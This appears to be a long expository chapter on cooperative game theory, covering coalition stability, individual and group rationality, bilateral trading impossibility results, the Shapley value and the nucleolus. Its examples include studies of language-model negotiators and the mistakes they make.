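Guo and colleagues calculate a coalition's value from its members' scores, each between 0 and 1, for mathematics, factual knowledge and logic. They take the best score on each skill, average the three, and subtract a coordination cost of 0.15 × k^1.3 for a coalition of k members. The members split the result equally.

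Guo and colleagues give an example of three agents with scores of (0.68, 0.30, 0.40), (0.40, 0.65, 0.30) and (0.30, 0.40, 0.76). They compare a pair with the full group to show that larger groups can be worse. The formula also gives each agent's worth alone. The first agent's scores average 0.46, and subtracting the cost of 0.15 for a group of one leaves 0.31.

| | Alone | In the pair of agents 1 and 2 | In the group of three |
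|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Agent 2 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Agent 3 | 0.34 | – | 0.02 |

Each agent does far better alone than in any pair or in the group of all three, so the only Nash-stable partition in this example has all three working separately.

The six agents in the experiment are in the same position. By the formula, each is worth between 0.51 and 0.57 alone, and none could get more than 0.20 in any group. They would still do better alone if coordination costs were zero. The best possible group would then have an average score of 0.76, which leaves at most 0.38 for each member of a pair, while the weakest agent has 0.66 by itself. The main reason is that the formula divides a test score among the members as if it were money, so a second member has to nearly double the score to make joining worthwhile.

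If stability depended on these payoffs, the only stable outcome would be six agents working alone. But the episodes with the most successful method ended with 2.8 coalitions on average, so at most 36% of them can have ended with every agent alone. At least half of the partitions counted as stable therefore contained an agent that, according to the formula, would have gained by leaving. Random assignment was also counted as stable 28.3% of the time, although a random choice among the 203 possible partitions of six agents would produce the stable one only about 0.5% of the time.

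The explanation is that Guo and colleagues checked stability by asking each agent three times whether it would prefer any other coalition and taking the majority answer. The 73.2% is therefore the share of episodes that ended with no agent saying it wanted to move. Guo and colleagues argue that stability depends mainly on consistency, and that an agent that consistently prefers a worse coalition still helps to keep a partition stable. This finding is useful to someone who wants teams that don't keep reshuffling, but it doesn't show that the agents were better off in their teams.

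The agents may have been right to stay. Accuracy rose along with stability, and if a team needs only one answer to a question, its members have no score to divide. The formula would then be wrong, and the agents' preferences may be sensible. To find out whether the formula or the preferences are wrong, a researcher would have to give the agents shares of a worth that they can really divide, and compare each agent's share with what it would have earned alone.

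Even with accurate payoffs, a Nash-stable partition may not exist. In an example from the appendix, a strong agent is worth 0.85 alone and a weak one 0.25, while together they are worth 0.63, or 0.32 each. The weak agent gains by joining the strong one, which then gains by leaving, so neither arrangement is stable. Staying apart has the higher total, 1.10 against 0.63, and would be stable if the strong agent could refuse a partner.

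## Checking that every agent gains by joining: individual rationality

The best partition determines which agents should work together, but each agent still has to decide whether to accept the terms it is offered. The formal test compares an agent's payoff with v({i}), its worth alone. In practice, an agent compares the offer with its outside option, which is what it expects to get by refusing, whether by working alone or in some other way. *PieArena (2026)*, a test of language models in business negotiations, uses the negotiators' term "best alternative to a negotiated agreement" and sets the threshold for accepting an offer at the value of the agent's best alternative.

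Suppose that coordination costs 8 million dollars a year per pair, so B and C are worth 72 together, and C offers B 25 of it. Whether B should accept depends on what happens if it refuses:

| If B refuses, it will | B gets | Accept 25? |
|---|---|---|
| Run its own business as before | 20 | yes |
| Run its own business while A and C merge and take some of its customers | 15 | yes |
| Merge with A, which accepts the 10 it earns now | 32 | no |
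| Try to merge with A, with an even chance of success | 26 | no |

The offer is the same in every row, but the threshold changes. In the emissions example, the threshold for a lone country also changed with the assumption about the other three, from 0.5 to 3.5 to 9.5. An agent should therefore name the alternative it has in mind, check that it is available, and subtract the cost of getting it. The other side benefits from making that alternative look bad, as C does when it talks about merging with A.

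C has the same alternative, worth 32. The two thresholds add up to 64, so the coalition's 72 is enough to meet both. If the thresholds add up to more than the coalition earns, no terms can satisfy everyone.

### Two meanings of the phrase

Writers on social dilemmas often use "individually rational" to describe how an agent acts within an arrangement, rather than whether it gains by joining. They mean that the agent can't gain by changing its own action while the others keep theirs, as when they call overfishing individually rational but bad for everyone. If this holds for every agent, their actions form a Nash equilibrium.

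The two farmers from the section on superadditivity show how much the meanings differ. After they merge and split their output equally, neither gains by changing only its own effort, so their effort levels form a Nash equilibrium, but both were better off apart. Under the contract that fixes their efforts, each nets 60.5, more than it would alone. But a farmer who could secretly cut its effort to 5.5 would net about 75.6, so the contract needs enforcement.

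A designer who wants a lasting arrangement usually needs both properties. *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) proposes monitoring, rewards and sanctions that make following the rules each AI agent's best response. These address behavior inside the system, but an agent that is free to leave could follow every rule while it is there and still prefer to be elsewhere. From here on, individual rationality refers only to the decision to join or stay.

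### When the group gains and a member loses

A merger can raise total profit and still leave one member worse off, because the gains may go to the others. Suppose coordination is free again and all three firms merge, for a total of 100. They close A's factory and move its orders to B and C, so A makes a profit of 4, B 41 and C 55. A would earn 10 alone, so it loses 6 by joining unless the others compensate it.

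The smallest transfer that fixes this is 6. In general, it is the sum of all members' shortfalls. B is 21 above its threshold and C is 25 above, so either could pay the whole amount. If another company offers A 14 a year for its business, the smallest transfer rises to 10.

Endriss, Maudet and colleagues (2011) prove in *Negotiating Socially Optimal Allocations of Resources* that side payments can make a deal individually rational exactly when the deal raises the agents' total utility. The agents can pay one another so that each keeps an equal share of the increase. The argument resembles the one for when an imputation exists, except that they require every agent in the deal to gain strictly, while the usual condition also allows an agent to gain nothing.

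Their example also shows why agents should judge a package as a whole. Agent 1 owns two items that are together worth 7 to it and 8 to agent 2. Selling both for 7.5 makes each agent better off by 0.5. But if agent 1 sells only one item, it loses either 4 or 5 in value, and agent 2 gains only 3. If the agents trade one item at a time and insist on gaining at every step, they never reach the better outcome. Single-item deals are enough when each item's value doesn't depend on what else the agent owns.

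Fele, Debada and colleagues (2021), in *Coalitional control for self-organizing agents*, find the same conflict in a simulated power grid. Five areas each have a controller that keeps the local frequency steady. The areas affect one another through the transmission lines, so the controllers can do better by sharing information and planning jointly. These are the accumulated costs, which measure how far each area strays from its targets and how much effort the controller uses:

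| Area | Separate control | Joint control | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.424 | 0.433 | +0.009 |
| 2 | 0.365 | 0.268 | −0.097 |
| 3 | 0.136 | 0.080 | −0.056 |
| 4 | 0.057 | 0.052 | −0.005 |
| 5 | 0.143 | 0.101 | −0.042 |
| Total | 1.125 | 0.934 | −0.191 |

Joint control cuts the total cost by 17%, but Area 1 does slightly worse than under separate control. A transfer of 0.009, less than a twentieth of the total saving, would be enough to compensate it. Area 2, 3 or 5 could transfer that much alone without ending up worse off, but Area 4 could not. Fele and colleagues use a procedure that starts from equal shares of the cost, then repeatedly picks a random group of areas and reduces the group's share if the group could do better separately. This lowers Area 1's share to 0.359 and leaves every area below its cost under separate control.

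These figures leave out the cost of cooperating. When Fele and colleagues add it, some areas end up worse off in some simulations, and the transfers only partly fix this. The comparison also assumes that if Area 1 refuses to join, all five areas go back to separate control. If the other four continued without it, Area 1's outside option could be better or worse than 0.424.

### When nobody knows the other side's threshold

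So far, we have assumed that all agents know what the others could get elsewhere. Endriss and colleagues warn that if this information is private, agents may understate their interest in a deal to get better terms, and so miss deals that would benefit both. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, prove that in a large class of cases no bargaining procedure can avoid this.

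Myerson and Satterthwaite study a seller who owns an object and a buyer who may want it. Each knows its own value for the object but only the range and probabilities of the other's value. Efficiency requires a sale whenever the buyer's value is higher than the seller's. They also require that no outsider adds money, that both sides play equilibrium strategies, and that each side, knowing its own value, expects not to lose by taking part.

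By the theorem, these requirements are incompatible if the two values are independent, every value in each range is possible, and the two ranges overlap. The proof covers all bargaining procedures at once by using the revelation principle. For any equilibrium of any procedure, a mediator could ask both sides for their values and then carry out what they would have done in that equilibrium with those values. We therefore only need to consider rules under which honest answers are an equilibrium.

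The simplest case has both values spread evenly between 0 and 1. On average, efficient trade creates a gain of 1/6. The following steps show why this is not enough:

1. Under efficient trade, a buyer with value v gets the object with probability v, because that is the chance that the seller's value is lower.
2. A buyer with a slightly higher value could pretend to have value v. It would get the object just as often, for the same payment, and enjoy it slightly more. To keep buyers honest, the expected gain therefore has to rise with v at a rate of v.
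3. A buyer with value 0 must expect to gain at least 0, so a buyer with value v must expect at least v²/2. The average of v²/2 between 0 and 1 is 1/6.
4. By the same reasoning, a seller with value s must expect at least (1 − s)²/2, which also averages 1/6.
5. Together the two sides need at least 1/3, but trade creates only 1/6. Somebody else has to supply the missing 1/6.

### Signing before, between and after

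The result depends on when the agents can refuse. Myerson and Satterthwaite note that Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet had already found rules that achieve efficiency without a subsidy, but some agents who know their own preferences may expect to lose under them. A rule of this kind for the even spread from 0 to 1 makes the buyer pay the seller

1/4 + (v² − s²)/2,

whether or not the object changes hands. With this payment, honest answers are an equilibrium, and the object always goes to the side that values it more.

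Before either side learns its value, each expects a gain of 1/12, so both should sign. Once they know their values, a buyer with value v expects v²/2 − 1/12 and a seller with value s expects (1 − s)²/2 − 1/12. Buyers with values below about 0.41 and sellers with values above about 0.59 therefore expect to lose. A buyer with value 0 and a seller with value 1 expect the largest loss, 1/12 each, and compensating both takes exactly the missing 1/6.

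Even more agents may regret signing once both values are revealed. If the buyer's value is 0.2 and the seller's is 0.6, the buyer pays 0.09 and gets nothing. Rules are hardest to design when agents must still be willing to take part at this last stage. Shimer and Werning (2015), in *Efficiency and Information Transmission in Bilateral Trading*, study a version of the problem in which either trader can walk away after learning the price.

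Partners who can make a binding commitment before they know how much a venture will matter to each of them can therefore reach agreements they could not reach later. This works only if someone enforces the agreement against the partner for whom it turns out badly.

### The best deal without a subsidy

If no outsider subsidizes the trade, some worthwhile trades must fail. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that, with both values spread evenly from 0 to 1, the best possible rule trades only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4. Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson had already found a simple game that achieves this. Both sides name a price at the same time, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade at the average. In equilibrium, a seller with value s asks for 2s/3 + 1/4 and a buyer with value v bids 2v/3 + 1/12. With values of 0.4 and 0.6, the seller asks for about 0.52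 and the buyer bids about 0.48, so they don't trade and miss a gain of 0.2.

The gap between the two values, d, has density 1 − d when the buyer's value is higher. The expected gain is therefore the integral of d(1 − d) from 1/4 to 1, which is 9/64. Myerson and Satterthwaite also work out what happens when the two sides can trade only through a broker who wants to maximize profit:

| Rule | Smallest gap that leads to a trade | Share of meetings that end in a trade | Expected total gain |
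|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient trade with a subsidy of 1/6 | 0 | 50% | 1/6 ≈ 0.167 |
| Best rule without a subsidy | 1/4 | 28% | 9/64 ≈ 0.141 |
| Profit-maximizing broker | 1/2 | 12.5% | 1/12 ≈ 0.083, half of it for the broker |

The best unsubsidized rule misses 44% of the worthwhile trades but only 16% of their total value, because it misses the trades with the smallest gains.

The theorem doesn't cover every case of private information. If the seller's value is known to be between 0 and 1 and the buyer's between 2 and 3, a fixed price of 1.5 always works. Myerson and Satterthwaite give another exception, in which the seller's value is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's is either 0 or 3, with equal chances. A price of 2 then produces every worthwhile trade, but it no longer does so once all the values in between are possible, however unlikely they are.

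The same reasoning applies to B and C, who gain 22 by merging. Suppose C knows only that B would earn between 20 and 30 alone, and B knows only that C would earn between 30 and 40. Payoffs of 31 and 41 add up to 72, and each is more than that firm could earn alone, so neither gains by exaggerating. If the upper limits were 35 and 45, no fixed split would satisfy both firms in every case. Each would then have a reason to overstate what it could earn alone, and the merger might fail even when it was worthwhile.

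### Who owns what at the start

An agent's outside option also depends on what it already owns. Suppose the two agents in the trading problem each own half of the object, and the one who values it more should end up with all of it. An agent with value v that refuses now keeps half the object, worth v/2 to it. An agent with value 1/2 gains least from taking part, because it is equally likely to buy or to sell. By the same steps as before, an agent with value v must expect a gain of at least (v − 1/2)²/2, which averages 1/24. The two agents together therefore need an expected gain of 1/12, and the transfer creates 1/6 on average, so efficient trade is possible without a subsidy.

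This is an instance of a theorem by the economists Peter Cramton, Robert Gibbons and Paul Klemperer. Figueroa and Skreta (2026), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading*, extend the analysis to two different assets, where the answer also depends on whether the assets are worth more together or apart:

| Starting point | Worth more as a pair | Worth less as a pair |
|---|---|---|
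| One agent owns both | efficient trade impossible | possible |
| Each agent owns one | possible | efficient trade impossible |

Efficient trade is "possible" here if it can work for some distributions of the agents' values, and "impossible" if it can't work for any. If each agent owns half of a valuable pair, each may pay more for the other half than its owner needs to give it up. An agent that owns two assets worth less as a pair may be glad to get rid of one. Figueroa and Skreta's assumption that an asset can be a burden, such as a patent with maintenance fees, matters for this second case.

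When agents plan to cooperate, who owns the patents, equipment or data before the negotiation can determine whether they reach an agreement, even if the final arrangement would be the same.

### Agreements that stop being attractive

An agent that gains from a whole agreement may still gain more by leaving partway through. Suppose B and C agree to cooperate for three years. They earn 72 a year, and each keeps the profits from its own products. C's products sell well early on and B's sell well later:

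| Payoff | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B under the agreement | 17 | 32 | 59 | 108 |
| C under the agreement | 55 | 40 | 13 | 108 |
| B alone | 20 | 20 | 20 | 60 |
| C alone | 30 | 30 | 30 | 90 |

Both firms gain if they stay for all three years. But after the first year, C can expect to earn another 53 by staying or another 60 by leaving. If C leaves, it ends up with 115 and B ends up with 57, less than B would have earned by never joining. If B foresees this, it should refuse at the start, and both firms lose a profitable agreement.

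The remedy is to schedule the payments so that at every date each firm expects at least as much from staying as from leaving. Game theorists call such an agreement time-consistent. Here C can pay a deposit of 17 in the first year and get it back in the third if it is still a member. Its payoffs become 38, 40 and 30, which still add up to 108. At the start of the second year, it can expect 70 by staying and 60 by leaving. At the start of the third, it can expect 30 either way, and a slightly larger deposit would make staying the better choice. A third party should hold the deposit, since otherwise B might keep it.

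Outside options can also change during an agreement. If B learns enough from C to earn 40 alone by the third year, the two thresholds add up to 70, so the firms can still agree if B gets between 40 and 42 that year. If B could earn 45 alone, the thresholds would add up to 75, and no division of the 72 could keep both firms in the agreement. They would then do better to separate after the second year, and should plan for that when they sign.

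Fele and colleagues build this kind of checking into their controllers, which re-estimate the worth of their coalitions at set times from the current state of the grid. Two coalitions merge only if both agree, but a group can leave on its own if separating now has a lower cost. Between checks, each member bears a fixed percentage of the coalition's actual cost. If a member's alternatives improve in the meantime, it has to wait for the next check to leave or ask for better terms.

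### Language models that accept losing deals

Companies have begun to let language models negotiate for them, so it matters whether the models refuse bad offers. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, had nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba bargain over the quantity and total price of an order. Both sides got nothing if they failed to agree, so any deal with a negative expected profit was worse than the outside option. Liang and Xu instructed the models to reject such deals.

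When each model negotiated with a copy of itself, at least one side accepted an expected loss in 19.2% of cases for the three weakest models, 0.6% for the three in the middle and 0.0% for the three strongest. Two older models that don't reason before answering, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B, accounted for nearly all of these deals, with rates of 36.2% and 20.0%. The weakest Google model, which does reason, had a rate of 2.9%. However, in 1,440 negotiations between different top models, Qwen3-Max took part in three losing deals as the seller.

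In about four in five of the mistakes, the buyer paid more than it could expect to earn. The seller only has to compare the payment with its production cost, but the buyer has to estimate sales. Suppose a buyer expects demand of about 40 units, can resell at 60 dollars each, and orders 60 units for 2,500 dollars. It will sell at most 40 on average, so it can expect to earn no more than 2,400 dollars and lose money on the order, even though it pays only about 42 dollars a unit.

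These losing deals barely affect joint profit, the usual measure of success. The models reached 95.4% of the maximum joint profit, and losing deals account for only about half a percentage point of the shortfall, so a company that tracked only joint profit could miss them.

Models did much better at this in *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which told 13 models the worst price they could accept and had them bargain with a simulated opponent. In a third of the negotiations, no price suited both sides. Twelve of the models never agreed to a deal in these cases, and the other did so once in 600 attempts. GPT-4o-mini was among the twelve, although it had accepted many losing deals in Liang and Xu's test.

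The likely explanation is that *TERMS-Bench* gives the model its threshold as a single number, while Liang and Xu's buyers had to work it out from the order size and the uncertain demand. GPT-4o-mini also reached a deal in only 52% of the *TERMS-Bench* cases where one was possible. Someone who delegates negotiations to a weaker model can have an ordinary program calculate the expected profit of each offer and block any that falls below the threshold.

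In a group of three or more, the voting rule also affects whether every agent gains. Ali (2026), in *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, had a language model play three representatives, each told to get the best payoff for its own group. In an earlier study with GPT-4.1, majority rule passed 15 of 24 offers, and each left one group with less than its fallback payoff. Under unanimity, only two offers passed, and both benefited all three groups.

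A veto lets each agent apply the test of individual rationality for itself, but it can't produce a good offer. Ali also ran 60 games with Qwen3-Next-80B in which two of the four possible plans benefited all three groups. The proposer chose one of these plans in only 6 games, compared with about 30 expected by chance. When Ali showed it how many groups gained under each plan, the number rose to 31. Across both versions, the voters approved all 37 offers that helped everyone, and the representative of the losing group voted against each of the other 83.

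## Sharing out everything the coalition earns: group rationality

Terms that every agent would accept can still waste value, as when the three firms earn 100 by merging but share out only 85. Group rationality excludes such terms by requiring the coalition to share out everything it earns.

Under Aumann's definition, a payoff vector is group rational if no feasible vector gives more to every agent. A vector is feasible if all the agents together can reach it with a joint strategy, including one chosen at random. How strict this condition is depends on whether the agents can pay one another.

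### With and without payments

With payments, the condition reduces to x(N) = v(N), which requires the agents to choose a plan that earns the most in total and to share out everything it earns. If another plan would earn more, they could switch to it, use payments to restore everyone's old payoff, and split the extra equally. The condition does not determine how they divide the total.

Without payments between members, group rationality may not determine what a coalition should do. In the voting example from Kaneko and Wooders, the two options pay the voters (10, 10, 0) and (0, 0, 15). If the voters have chosen the second option and payments are legal, they can switch to the first, and voters 1 and 2 can each pay voter 3 a sum of 8. The payoffs become (2, 2, 16), so everyone gains, which means the second option was not group rational. If the law forbids payments, the second option is group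 rational despite its lopsided payoffs and lower total, because switching would hurt voter 3.

Aumann's wording is lenient in another way. Suppose two agents can choose between payoffs of (10, 10) and (10, 20) and can't pay each other. The payoffs (10, 10) are group rational by his definition, because the first agent can't get more. Pareto optimality, the stricter condition economists usually prefer, excludes (10, 10) because the second agent could gain 10 without the first losing anything. If payments are possible, the agents can choose (10, 20) and the second can pay the first 5, which leaves both better off than at (10, 10), so the two conditions agree.

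### One name for two conditions

Most game theorists call x(N) = v(N) efficiency, and some call it collective rationality or Pareto optimality. The term "group rationality" can be confusing because Airiau uses it for a different requirement, that every coalition S receives at least v(S). Kaneko and Wooders call this coalitional rationality. Together with efficiency, it defines the core.

An equal split of the firms' 100 is group rational in Aumann's sense, because it shares out the whole amount, but not in Airiau's, because B and C would get 66.7 between them and could earn 80 as a pair. Readers of applied papers should check which formula the term refers to. From here on, "group rational" has Aumann's meaning.

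The right total to share out can be larger than v(N), because the players may do better by splitting into smaller coalitions. *Cohesive efficiency in TU-games*, by Béal, Casajus and colleagues (2019), gives an example of three customers who want 1, 2 and 3 units of a product. Making q units at one plant costs 3q²/20 + 2q + 2. A single plant for all three costs 19.4, but one plant for the first two customers and another for the third cost 9.35 each, or 18.7 in total. Sharing a bill of 19.4 therefore wastes 0.7, however the customers divide it. Béal and colleagues require the payoffs to add up to the best total over all partitions of the players into coalitions, and call this cohesive efficiency. That total is the grand coalition's worth in the superadditive cover.

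### Why the two conditions don't change the core

A division is in the core if no coalition has an objection to it. A coalition has an objection when some other outcome gives each of its members more and it can secure those payoffs by itself. Theorists can count every feasible payoff vector as an outcome, or require outcomes to be individually rational, group rational, or both. Stricter rules remove some candidates for the core, but they also remove some outcomes that coalitions could use to object, so a bad division might survive.

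Aumann proved that this never happens when each agent has a finite number of strategies, so all four choices give the same core. The firms' example shows why when payoffs are transferable. Suppose B and C object to the equal split with the vector (0, 40, 40). Stricter rules would exclude this vector because it wastes 20 and gives A less than it could earn alone. But B and C can instead propose (20, 40, 40), which meets both conditions and gives them the same payoffs. In any superadditive game, the objectors can keep their payoffs while the outsiders get at least their stand-alone worths and share whatever is left. Divisions that fail either condition are never in the core, because an agent that gets less than it could earn alone objects, and all the agents together object to waste.

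Without payments the repair is harder, because removing the waste may change what the objectors get. Aumann's proof requires the feasible set to have flat faces, which it always does when there are finitely many strategies. He gives a counterexample with a curved set and three players, any two of whom can secure up to ½ each. Players 1 and 3 can object to the payoffs (0, 1, 0) by proposing (½, ½, ½), which is wasteful. But every outcome that isn't wasteful either gives player 3 a payoff of 1, which is more than the pair can secure, or leaves player 1 with 0. If only group rational outcomes count, players 1 and 3 no longer have a valid objection, and (0, 1, 0) enters the core.

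An analyst with a finite list of options can therefore discard wasteful and individually irrational divisions before looking for the core, without changing which divisions are in it.

### How agents lose value

Few agents set out to leave money unshared. They usually lose it while they negotiate, or afterwards, when someone has to enforce the deal.

Delay is the easiest loss to overlook, because the final agreement may look perfect. The three firms gain 40 million dollars a year by merging, so three months of haggling over terms costs them 10 million. Liang and Xu measured this loss in negotiations between language models. In the setting with the smallest penalty for delay, each extra round reduced both sides' payoffs by 10%. The models captured 95.2% of the maximum joint profit before counting delay and 74.7% after, because they took 3.39 rounds on average. Equilibrium play takes 1.25 rounds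 on average and keeps 97.5%.

Delay also changes the ranking of models. Averaged over all settings, Qwen3-Max and Gemini-2.5-Flash both captured 98.7% before delay was counted. Once it was counted, Qwen3-Max kept 50.8% and Gemini-2.5-Flash kept 79.3%, because Qwen3-Max bargained for 3.75 rounds and Gemini-2.5-Flash for 2.45. Liang and Xu treat these figures as a stress test, since two programs can exchange offers in seconds. The actual loss per round depends on whether a person has to approve each offer.

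Negotiations also break down. *How Well Does Bargaining Work in Consumer Markets* (Freyberger and Larsen, 2025) estimates that, for the median product on eBay, 37% of negotiations end without a sale even when the buyer values the item more than the seller. The share of value lost is probably below 37%, because the trades that fail tend to be the ones with the least to gain, as in Myerson and Satterthwaite's example.

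Agents can agree on a deal that wastes some of the value available to them. In *Mind or Message*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 160 pairs of language models negotiate job offers and supply contracts, each with five issues and five options per issue. Each side had a private table of points, and the pair could not exchange points. The researchers could list all 3,125 possible deals and identify the Pareto optimal ones. The models agreed in 96.2% of cases, but only 0.7% of the deals were Pareto optimal, and the average deal left 20.5% of the available joint value unclaimed.

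The 0.7% overstates the failure, since only 1.1% of the deals that both sides would accept are Pareto optimal. The unclaimed value is the better measure, and on it the models did only slightly better than picking an acceptable deal at random, which leaves 24.1% unclaimed. Each negotiation included one issue on which both sides wanted the same setting, but the models missed that setting in 76.6% of their deals. Permission to lie explains little of the unclaimed value, because pairs told to be honest still left 19.5% unclaimed. When asked afterwards what mattered most to the other side, the models were right about half the time.

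In other tests, AI negotiators also often reach agreements that are not Pareto optimal. *From Chats to Markets* (2026) covers 160 trading tasks. Claude reached a Pareto optimal contract most often, in 21.2% of cases, and GPT-5.4 did so in 14.5%.

Enforcement uses up value after the agents have agreed. According to the World Bank's *Why it matters*, taking a standard commercial dispute through the local courts cost less than 10% of the claim in Norway, more than 80% in Zimbabwe, and more than the claim itself in Cambodia, Papua New Guinea and Timor-Leste. The World Bank last collected such data in 2019. Its standard claim was twice the average yearly income or $5,000, whichever was greater, so firms that argue over millions would probably lose a smaller share.

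Such a cost is waste only if the coalition could have avoided it. If B and C need a third party to hold the deposit that keeps C in their three-year agreement, and the cheapest one charges 1 million dollars, the fee lowers v(BC), and sharing out everything that remains is group rational. If they pay a law firm 3 million for the same service, they waste 2 million.

### Four ways to divide the 100

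Suppose that the firms avoid all these losses and have exactly 100 to share, with free coordination. Here are the results of four well-known rules:

| Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| Stand-alone worth plus an equal share of the gain | 23.3 | 33.3 | 43.3 |
| Shapley value | 18.3 | 38.3 | 43.3 |
| Nucleolus | 15 | 42.5 | 42.5 |

All four are individually and group rational for these firms, but B and C would reject the first two because they could earn 80 as a pair.

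An equal split needs only one number, v(N), and suits partners whose contributions are similar or impossible to measure. However, it ignores what the agents could earn elsewhere. If C could earn 40 alone, the game would still be superadditive, but C would refuse an equal share of 33.3.

The second rule, equal surplus division, fixes this. Each firm gets its stand-alone worth plus a third of the gain of 40, so the division is individually rational whenever any division is. The Nash bargaining solution gives the same numbers. It chooses the feasible outcome with the highest product of the agents' gains, and when the gains have a fixed sum, their product is highest when they are equal. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process* (2026) lists the four properties that single out Nash's solution. It is Pareto optimal, it treats agents in identical positions alike, it doesn't depend on the units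 of each agent's utility, and removing options that the agents would not have chosen leaves it unchanged. It also works when agents can't pay one another, whereas the other three rules in the table would need modification. But Nash's solution and equal surplus division don't depend on what pairs are worth, so A would still get 23.3 if BC were worth 50 instead of 80.

### The Shapley value

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced his value in 1953. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, describes it as what a player can expect to add to a coalition that forms at random. Imagine that the agents join one at a time, with every order equally likely, and that each receives the amount by which it raises the coalition's worth. An agent's Shapley value is its average payment over all orders:

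φ_i = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every group S that doesn't contain i, including the empty group, and |S| is the number of its members. The first bracket is the share of the n! orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. They can arrive in |S|! orders, and the agents after i in (n − |S| − 1)! orders. For firm A, the calculation has four rows:

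| Already in when A joins | A adds | Share of orders | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 10 | 1/3 | 3.33 |
| B | 50 − 20 = 30 | 1/6 | 5.00 |
| C | 50 − 30 = 20 | 1/6 | 3.33 |
| B and C | 100 − 80 = 20 | 1/3 | 6.67 |

The products add up to 18.33. The payments add up to 100 in every order, so their averages do too, and the Shapley value is always group rational.

It is also individually rational in every superadditive game, and the proof is short.

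1. Take any agent i and any order of joining, and let S be the agents ahead of i.
2. S and {i} have no member in common, so v(S ∪ {i}) ≥ v(S) + v({i}). Agent i therefore adds at least v({i}).
3. This holds in every order, so i's average payment is at least v({i}) as well.

The proof only uses mergers in which a single agent joins a group, so weak superadditivity is enough. Without it, an agent's Shapley value can fall below what it earns alone. For example, if each pair of firms spends c on coordination, A's Shapley value is 18.3 − c, which is less than the 10 it earns alone once c exceeds 8.3. The AI pairs that Sun and colleagues tested were not superadditive either, and their members' Shapley shares fell below the members' own scores.

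Shapley derived the value from four requirements. The shares must add up to v(N). Renaming the agents must not change what they get. An agent that adds only its stand-alone worth to every group it joins must get that worth. If the agents play two separate games, their shares in the combined game must be the sums of their shares in each. Only one rule meets all four. The last requirement is mathematically convenient, but it isn't obvious why a fair rule should have to meet it.

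*Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity* (Young, 1982) replaces linearity with a condition whose purpose is clearer. If a change in the game raises or leaves unchanged what an agent adds to every group, that agent's share should not fall. The Shapley value is the only rule that meets this condition, shares out everything and treats agents alike. This is useful to a firm deciding whether to invest in its own productivity, because its share will not fall if the investment doesn't reduce what it adds to any group.

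Another argument for the Shapley value is that any two agents gain equally from each other's presence. When A, B and C divide their proceeds by this rule, B gets 38.3. If C left, A and B would divide their 50 by the same rule and B would get 30, so C's presence is worth 8.3 to B. If B left, C would get 35 of the 50 it earns with A, so B's presence is also worth 8.3 to C. Béal and colleagues cite a proof by the economist Roger Myerson that the Shapley value is the only rule that shares out the whole worth and has this balance for every pair of agents.

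The random joining order is only a way to calculate the shares, and it would work badly as a payment plan. If the firms really joined one at a time and received their contributions on the spot, C would get 30 for joining first and at least 40 for joining later. A and B would also gain by waiting, so nobody would want to go first. Lim (2026), in *Stable Allocations, Unstable Payment Paths*, proves that this problem arises in every convex game (one in which an agent adds more to larger groups) unless cooperation creates no value.

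Lim's remedy is to keep an account for each member at every stage and pay each member the change in its account. Suppose B joins first and receives 20. When C joins, B's account rises to 37 and C's is 43, so B receives another 17. When A joins, B's account rises to its Shapley value of 38.3, C's rises to 43.3, and A receives 18.3. If the accounts for every other group also add up to its worth and end at the same three figures, each firm's total is the same whenever it joins. In some games, an early member must pay money back when a later one arrives, which not every contract allows.

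### The nucleolus

The mathematician David Schmeidler introduced the nucleolus in 1969. It is based on each coalition's complaint about a division, v(S) − x(S), which is how much more its members could earn on their own. A negative complaint means that they would earn less on their own. To find the nucleolus, we choose the imputations that make the largest complaint as small as possible, then among those the ones that do the same for the next largest, and so on until only one is left. For the firms, this takes two steps.

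1. A's complaint is 10 − x_A, and the complaint of B and C together is 80 − (100 − x_A). Whatever A gets, these two add up to −10, so the best way to limit the larger one is to make both −5. That gives A 15 and leaves 85 for B and C.
2. The next largest complaints are those of AB, 35 − x_B, and AC, 35 − x_C. They are equal when B and C get 42.5 each.

C can earn 10 more alone than B can, but this doesn't affect the result, because both firms already get so much more than their stand-alone worths that their complaints as single firms never matter. A's ability to earn 50 with either of them does affect it.

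The nucleolus always exists, and it lies in the core whenever the core isn't empty. In Kaneko and Wooders's voting game with payments, the core is empty because no division satisfies every pair of voters. The nucleolus gives the three voters 8.3, 8.3 and 3.3, which leaves each pair 3.3 short of what it could get. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process* recommends the nucleolus as the natural fallback for systems of independently owned agents when the core is empty.

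Kaneko and Wooders doubt that comparing complaints means much, because it treats a complaint of 5 from A, a single firm, as equal to a complaint of 5 that B and C share. They find the Shapley value less problematic, because it only requires that agents care about their average payment. They also warn against calling either rule fair just because it is symmetric, since the game itself may be unfair.

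### Choosing a rule

The Shapley value and the nucleolus differ most when some agents can replace others. Suppose one agent owns a right glove, two others own a left glove each, and a pair of gloves sells for 6 dollars. The Shapley value gives the owner of the right glove 4 dollars and the others 1 dollar each, even though the group could do without either one of them. The nucleolus gives the owner of the right glove all 6 dollars, because either of the others would accept almost nothing to avoid being left out. If the second left glove is useful as a spare, the worths of the coalitions should include its value, and the nucleolus may then pay its owner too.

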